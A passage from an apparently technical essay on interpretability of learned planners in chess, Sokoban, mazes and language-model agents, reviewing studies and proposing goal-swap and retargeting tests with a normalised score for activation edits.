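*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) comes closer to separating search from evaluation. The researchers read off the move that Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer already favours the winning move, but the final output is a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. Look-ahead still worked, in that the third move's square still mattered and probes could still read the later moves of the winning line.

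The network's preference changed, with later layers increasingly favouring safe play. The winning move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced it with a quiet move in 68.3%. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the network still had the right answer until the final feed-forward step, the last computation before the policy head. Steering the network away from its preference for safety recovered the solution in 71.7% of the puzzles.

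In these puzzles, a late preference can change the network's decision while the look-ahead remains intact, and editing that preference can change the decision back. We would expect this if search and at least one part of evaluation were separable. The 71.7% figure is less conclusive than it looks because most of the solutions are sacrifices, which a general push towards aggressive moves would favour even without help from look-ahead. A more direct test would disable look-ahead, steer the network in the same way, and measure how much of the recovery disappears.

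It is also debatable whether a preference for safety counts as evaluation, since it may be a habit of favoring certain kinds of moves, unconnected to the outcomes that look-ahead predicts. The value head's ratings support this reading. When the researchers gave the value head the positions after the winning move and after the move the network preferred, it rated the winning move's position higher in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. The network can therefore choose the worse move even when its value head ranks the resulting positions correctly. Improving only the value head wouldn't fix this when the network plays without its outer search.

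### The swaps that remain

None of the Sokoban and chess studies discussed here reports an interchange score for search versus evaluation. Their edits change a plan, disturb a square or shift a preference, but none combines a search result from one run with a goal from another.

The DRC is the easier place to start. To test a goal swap, a researcher could build pairs of levels with the same walls, boxes and agent position but different targets, chosen so that the first push differs. They would copy the target channels from one run into the other at every tick and stop the original targets from re-entering from the board. They should do this twice, once with the path channels frozen at their old values and once with the network free to update them. A factored planner should pass both tests. If the account of growing segments is right, the DRC will fail with its plan frozen and do much better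 when it can search again.

A search swap would keep the targets the same and copy the path channels from a level with different walls. The most interesting copied routes are those that the current level's walls block. If the network prunes the blocked part and repairs the route, its evaluation can handle a plan that it didn't build for that level. If it follows the route into the wall, pruning probably depends on having built the plan in that level. A double swap would show whether the two kinds of transfer work together.

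The goal is harder to vary in chess because it is always to win. A researcher could instead vary the outcome of a fixed line, for example by finding pairs of positions in which the same three moves are legal and plausible but win in only one. Copying the network's activations at the third-move square from one position to the other would test whether its choice follows the outcome while the line stays the same. Varying the goal would require a network trained on two objectives, such as ordinary chess and the variant in which players try to lose all their pieces, with an input that specifies the game.

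## Testing whether the planner can be given a new goal

Wentworth's proposal for redirecting a learned planner works only if the network will pursue any goal an engineer writes into it, including goals it never pursued in training. Each measure from the earlier sections provides some evidence about this, but none tests it on its own.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
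| High goal-swap accuracy | Writing a familiar goal into this part changes the choice as the causal model predicts | Whether an unfamiliar goal would work, and whether the part is a parasite feature |
| High search-swap accuracy | The evaluation can use a search result from another run | Whether the search finds the outcomes that a new goal depends on |
| Low Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) | The causal model predicts the sampled interventions, including those on unmapped parts | Goals outside the sampled range, rare faults, and maps contrived to fit |
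| Low shared information, with the goal set by hand | Changing the goal barely changes the part that holds the search result | Whether the rest of the network can use that result with a new goal |
| High modularity | Connections or activity fall mostly within separate groups | What each group does, and whether any edit to it would work |

### Goals that never occurred in training

Interchange interventions copy goals from runs in which the network was already pursuing them, so the accuracy score of Geiger and colleagues covers only goals that some input expresses. Training has also prepared the rest of the planner for these goals. For example, the two-colour planner can pass every swap between red and blue and still be unable to seek green.

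CAE goes a little further, because Méloux and colleagues draw the values for their interventions from the whole range that the causal model allows, including combinations that no ordinary run produces. But the researcher chooses that range and needs a map that turns each value into activations. If the goal is a square in a maze and the network stores its row and column as two numbers, the map extends naturally to squares that never held a goal. There may be no obvious way to turn "gem" into activations if the training goals were keys and coins.

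Some new aims, such as "reach the coin, but never pass a key" and "take the longest route", change how the planner should score outcomes, so they aren't values of g. If the network has never scored outcomes that way, a researcher has no run from which to copy the new evaluation.

### Three kinds of edit

A formula in Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOKE*, which describes a way of training language-model agents, helps to distinguish the edits an engineer might make. In slightly simplified form, it is:

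worth of an action for a goal = Σ (probability of each outcome, given the action) × (usefulness of that outcome for the goal)

The probabilities don't depend on the goal. Placing an order on a shopping site has the same consequences whatever the agent is trying to do, and the goal only changes how useful those consequences are.

Forcing a plan fixes the actions and bypasses this calculation. Changing a represented goal keeps the network's method of evaluating usefulness but applies it to a different goal. Replacing the evaluation changes the method itself.

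The Sokoban edits that made the network take a longer route forced a plan on it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, did something similar with Qwen-3 language models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model planning to write "accountant" must first write "an". Hanna and Ameisen found features that represent the planned word. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. When it had correctly chosen "an", switching them off made "an" less likely. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models favour anyway.

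Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning only if the representation causes the model to write the planned word and also shapes the words before it. Decoding a future word isn't enough, because a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and that task needs no planning. Their standard also suits a forced plan in a maze, where the agent's earlier steps should fit the plan. But even a perfect result wouldn't be retargeting, because the engineer has done the search and would have to repeat it for the next maze.

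An edit that changes the planner's represented goal, such as from a key to a coin, should work in many mazes without further help. The planner has to find its own route to the coin, wherever the coin is. A goal swap is an edit of this kind, limited to goals the planner already represents.

Replacing the evaluation is easy in a program whose scorer is separate from its search, such as the version of Stockfish that had two scorers. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) describes planners that use a learned model to predict the results of actions and score the predictions by their distance from a target. With the model and the planner frozen, replacing the final goal with a nearby target from recorded experience let the planners reach goals they otherwise missed. Searching harder with the final goal as the target didn't match these gains.

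The same work proves that scoring by distance to the goal can leave a planner stuck even when its predictions are perfect. For example, an agent in a dead end with the goal just behind the wall has to move away from the goal to get out, so if it looks only a few steps ahead, staying put scores best. If a planner fails after someone replaces its evaluation, its search may therefore be perfectly separable but too shallow for the new scores.

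### How to test an edit

Held-out goals are the most direct test of a goal edit. Keeping gems out of the map's training data, as in the earlier checklist, tests only the map. To test retargeting, the researcher should use a planner that has never sought gems. To test a replaced evaluation, the researcher should hold out a whole way of scoring, such as "avoid keys", as well as particular objects. To test a forced plan, the researcher should use a new kind of plan in a new maze.

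An edit can also give the agent the right goal while damaging its planning. The agent may then reach the coin only by wandering into it, which is too unreliable to be useful. To detect this damage, the researcher should compare route lengths, dead ends and success rates for old and new goals at similar distances. The researcher can also write the current goal back in by the same method as a control. If performance drops, the edit itself is disruptive. When the engineer forces a plan, the researcher should check whether the agent still handles the steps the engineer left open.

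The last test compares the edited network with a ceiling, the unedited network's performance when the goal is changed in its input. If the unedited planner solves only 90% of mazes when the instruction names the coin as the goal, the edited one shouldn't be expected to solve 100%. For a forced plan, the ceiling is the unedited network's performance in a maze changed to make that plan the best one, for example by blocking the shorter route. For a replaced evaluation, there may be no input that expresses the new scores, in which case the nearest substitute is a copy of the network trained further on those scores.

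A normalised score puts these results on one scale:

score = (edited − unedited) / (ceiling − unedited)

Suppose an agent told to find the key ends up at the coin in 10% of mazes. After an edit, it does so in 58%. Without the edit, it does so in 90% when told to find the coin. The score is (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60, so the edit produced 60% of the increase that changing the instruction did.

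This score is only a convenience, so researchers should report it with the three figures it is calculated from. An edit that raises success from 10% to 13% under a ceiling of 15% also scores 0.60, though few engineers would call the two edits equally good. The score becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the unedited result.

### An early attempt in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with most of these comparisons. The network had 3.5 million parameters and had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

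A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at these grids and found eleven channels whose activity follows the cheese. They replaced those channels' activations with ones from another maze and checked the most likely action at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Across 200 mazes, this action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the maze the activations came from, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

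This is close to a goal swap, but it measures how often the action changed, not whether the new action was right. Moving the cheese shouldn't always change the action at that square, so there is no clear maximum to compare the 40% with. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry information besides the cheese's position.

For the retargeting test, the researchers removed the cheese and chose a target square. They set one activation in one channel, at the place corresponding to the target, to +5.5. In another version, they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. They measured success by the probability of each step along the direct route to the target, combined as a geometric mean:

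path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13 × 13 mazes, the path probability, averaged over every square the agent could occupy, was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square gave a higher probability than either edit.

These are averages per step, so they are higher than the chance of completing a route. On a ten-step route with a path probability of 0.647, the agent has a 1.3% chance of reaching the target without deviating. Editing more channels raises the path probability to 0.695, which doubles that chance to 2.6%. The agent could also reach the target after a detour, which this measure doesn't count.

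Most of the target squares lay outside the region where the cheese appeared in training, so this experiment tested held-out goals, at least in the sense of new locations. Retargeting worked less well the further a target was from the path to the top-right corner, but at every distance the agent was more likely to reach the target with the edits than without them. The edited network could therefore steer the agent to some unfamiliar locations, but the agent still tended strongly toward the part of the maze where the cheese had appeared in training.

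Calculating the normalised score requires the average path probability for the unedited network and for the network when the cheese is actually moved. With invented values of 0.50 and 0.80, the single-channel edit would score 0.49 and the eleven-channel edit 0.65. If the unedited value were 0.60 instead, the scores would drop to 0.24 and 0.48. The eleven-channel edit's path probability of 0.695 is hard to interpret without the unedited figure, because some targets lie on routes the network takes anyway.

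### What the remaining gap means

Because the result was better with real cheese, Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has cheese-seeking machinery beyond the eleven channels. The improvement from one channel to eleven makes this plausible, because it suggests that the network stores the cheese's location in several places. Any copy that an engineer misses can cause trouble, as happened in the planner with a spare goal.

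The gap could also come from the edits being crude. Real cheese produces a pattern of activity in each channel, whereas the researchers wrote in a single value. To separate the two explanations, someone could run the same maze with the cheese on the target square and copy all eleven channels from that run. If this closed the gap, the original edit was too simple; if not, the missing information would have to be in the other 117 channels. Copying the whole layer at every step should match the ceiling exactly, because the later layers receive no other input. Adding channels a few at a time would then show which ones hold the missing information.

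The edits also retargeted the agent only in a limited sense. When the researchers subtracted the difference that cheese makes to the layer's activations in a given maze, the agent often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference didn't make the agent seek cheese more. Subtracting the same difference in a second maze also worked, but only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. This suggests that the channels mostly record where the cheese is, and that its value to the agent depends on something else. Editing the channels could therefore send the agent to a new place, but probably couldn't make it avoid cheese or prefer long routes.

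### Evaluations that are readable but not used

An engineer has to find an evaluation before replacing it, and the obvious way to look is with a probe. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) show how probing can go wrong. They studied the language models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B acting as agents in two tasks. In Grid, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 map and sees only the four neighbouring squares, though its prompt lists everything it has found so far. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits an instruction and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

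For Grid, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict how far the agent would be from its goal after each possible move, given the walls it had found. In 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the agent chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8% of states. In WebShop, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 39.8% to 43.9% of cases. They call this value-policy dissociation.

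A probe trained on correct answers might construct a ranking that the model never computes. Grid provides some evidence against this, because the probe also did well where a known wall forced a detour and simply counting squares to the goal gave the wrong order. But this doesn't show that the model uses the ranking.

Luo and colleagues tested this by steering the models' activations along the direction that the probe reads. When they changed the activations by the amount needed to favour the better move, the models' preferences barely changed. Larger pushes worked at some layers, but not consistently.

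They had more success with directions learned from natural changes in value. In Grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in one square, which was blocked in the first prompt and free in the second. They fitted a linear map from the change in the probe's values to the change in the activations. In WebShop, they fitted a similar map to the differences between pairs of products. Pushing the activations along the resulting directions shifted the models' preferences more reliably, mainly in later layers. Random directions of the same size didn't have this effect consistently.

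A two-neuron layer shows how the two directions can differ. Let v be +1 when going left is better and −1 when going right is better, and let b represent a habit unrelated to the goal. The neurons hold v + b and b. Subtracting the second from the first always gives v, so a probe can rank the moves perfectly. But suppose the agent goes left only when the neurons' sum, v + 2b, is positive.

If left is better and the habit favours right, then v = 1 and b = −1, and the neurons hold 0 and −1. The probe correctly reads 1, but the neurons sum to −1, so the agent goes right. Steering along the probe's direction raises the first neuron and lowers the second by the same amount, so the probe's reading rises but the sum stays at −1 however far we steer. When v changes naturally, only the first neuron changes. Raising that neuron alone by 2 brings the sum to 1, and the agent goes left.

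The last step used the probe to pick the better action and the learned direction to steer the model towards it, throughout whole episodes.

| Task and measure | Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, success rate | Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 30% |
| Grid, success rate | GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 64% |
| Grid, success rate | Qwen2.5 32B | 59% | 68% |
| WebShop, mean reward | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.473 | 0.501 |
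| WebShop, mean reward | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, mean reward | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.358 | 0.452 |

Every result improved, but some of the gains are small. The increase for GPT-OSS-20B in Grid is six maps out of 100. In the best WebShop case, steering changed 55.1% of the decisions it was applied to and raised reward by 0.094. There is also no ceiling to compare these results with. An agent that always carries out the probe's first choice would be a natural one, but Luo and colleagues deliberately left it out because they wanted to influence the model's own choice.

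It is unclear what the learned direction represents. Marking a square as blocked changes the value of some moves, but it also changes the model's representation of the map. Steering in Grid could therefore work partly by making the agent act as if there were a wall. As with the cheese channels, an edit that seems to change a value may instead change how the model represents its environment.

Steering only helped these agents pursue the goal in their instructions; it did not give them a new one. The result still matters for retargeting, because the evaluation a probe can read may not be the one that drives the agent's choices. An engineer could find a clear, accurate evaluation with a probe, rewrite it, and see almost no change in behaviour. The value heads of the Sokoban and chess networks pose a similar problem, but they are known to be separate outputs. In a language model, nothing marks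 the readable evaluation as separate from the one that drives choices.

### A goal that one layer can't change

Goals can also be readable without being easy to edit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on fully visible grids. A nonlinear probe of the activations placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, even on 15 × 15 grids.

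The researchers then copied activations between pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which either the agent or the goal had moved. They chose pairs where no action was best in both grids and the model had picked a best action in each. Copying at one layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, but copying at all layers together always did. In a control where the same action was best in both grids, copying left the model's action unchanged in all 144 cases.

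The success with all layers is less informative than it sounds. According to the main text, it worked only at the part of the prompt that contains the grid or at the token just before the action. Copying every layer across the grid is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, so it is closer to an upper bound on what an edit could achieve than to an edit of the goal alone. Copying every layer just before the action is close to copying the answer. Neither intervention isolates a goal that the model could plan toward in a new situation.

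The failures with single layers don't rule out such a goal. Arghal and colleagues tried only three layers, one at a time. A model can recover the old goal from other layers and parts of the prompt that still contain it, so an edit covering several layers might work without replacing everything. Arghal and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and suggest looking for the smallest intervention that changes the action.

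The agent also responded to objects that had nothing to do with its stated goal. In grids with a key but no door, the key was useless, yet the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, rewriting the goal square would not remove this attraction. A retargeting test should therefore include objects that may attract the agent but aren't needed for either the old goal or the new one.

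Poor performance with a new goal can also come from an inaccurate internal map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's suboptimal moves were optimal on the map that the researchers decoded from its activations. The decoded maps were blurry, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that many mistakes came from misjudging the layout rather than ignoring the goal. Comparison with the ceiling can help check this, because an agent with an inaccurate map should make similar mistakes when the new goal is in its instructions.

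### Passing every swap and still planning badly

Shah's objection to Wentworth's proposal, that a planner's heuristics may be specific to its goal, applies even if an engineer finds the right goal variable and can edit it cleanly. A planner can pass every swap test and still plan badly for a new goal.

Suppose each maze has 42 possible routes. One leads to a key, one to a coin and one to a gem, but the planner was trained only to find keys and coins. Checking every route takes too long, so it has learned to shortlist ten. It always includes the key and coin routes, whichever goal it has been given, and chooses the other eight without regard to gems. It then works out where the ten routes lead and takes the one that leads to its goal.

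In this planner, s is the list of what the ten routes reach, and g is the goal object. Goal swaps between key and coin succeed every time because the list contains both. Search swaps and double swaps also succeed. The list doesn't depend on the current goal, so the information flow from the goal to the search result is 0 bits.

Suppose an engineer sets g to "gem" and the comparison is general enough to accept it. The planner takes the gem route whenever that route is on the list, but the list includes it in only 8 of 40 mazes (20%). CAE would still be low, even if the researcher included gems among the values of g, because the causal model accurately describes this planner, including its poor search for gems. The model correctly predicts that the planner will find a gem only if the list contains a gem route.

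The normalised score wouldn't reveal the problem either. Asking for a gem in the instructions doesn't change the shortlist, so the ceiling is also 20%. If the planner never took the gem route before the edit, the score is (0.20 − 0) / (0.20 − 0) = 1, which looks perfect.

An ordinary path-finding program can confirm that every maze has a route to the gem and that the gems are no harder to reach than the keys. The planner finds 100% of the keys but only 20% of the gems, so the fault is in the planner and not the mazes. To learn whether its search or its evaluation is responsible, the researcher can add the gem route to the list by hand. If the planner then takes that route, the evaluation works and the search had failed to list it.

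The researcher can also measure how success grows with the amount of search. If the planner can add random routes to its list, it must check 34 routes to find the gem in 80% of mazes, but ten are always enough to find the key. Nobody can count routes directly in a real network, so the researcher can instead vary how long the network computes before its first move, as the Sokoban experimenters did by making their agent stand still.

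Training on a wider range of goals might prevent the problem. Guo and colleagues argue that an agent that sees each situation with only one goal can get by on habits, such as always placing the order when it reaches a checkout page. They hold the situation fixed and train the agent to rank the same actions under different goals. An agent whose goal is to buy now should place the order, while one whose goal is to revise its selection should return to the cart, so a habit based only on the page can't be right for both goals. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 theoretical result by Richens and colleagues that an agent competent across a rich enough set of goals must contain a model of its world that researchers can recover from its behaviour.

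The same comparison works as a test if some of the goals are new. But ranking actions someone else has listed tests only whether the agent can judge them. The shortlist planner, for example, would rank the gem route first if it were among the options. So the test also has to require the agent to find the route itself within a limited search time.
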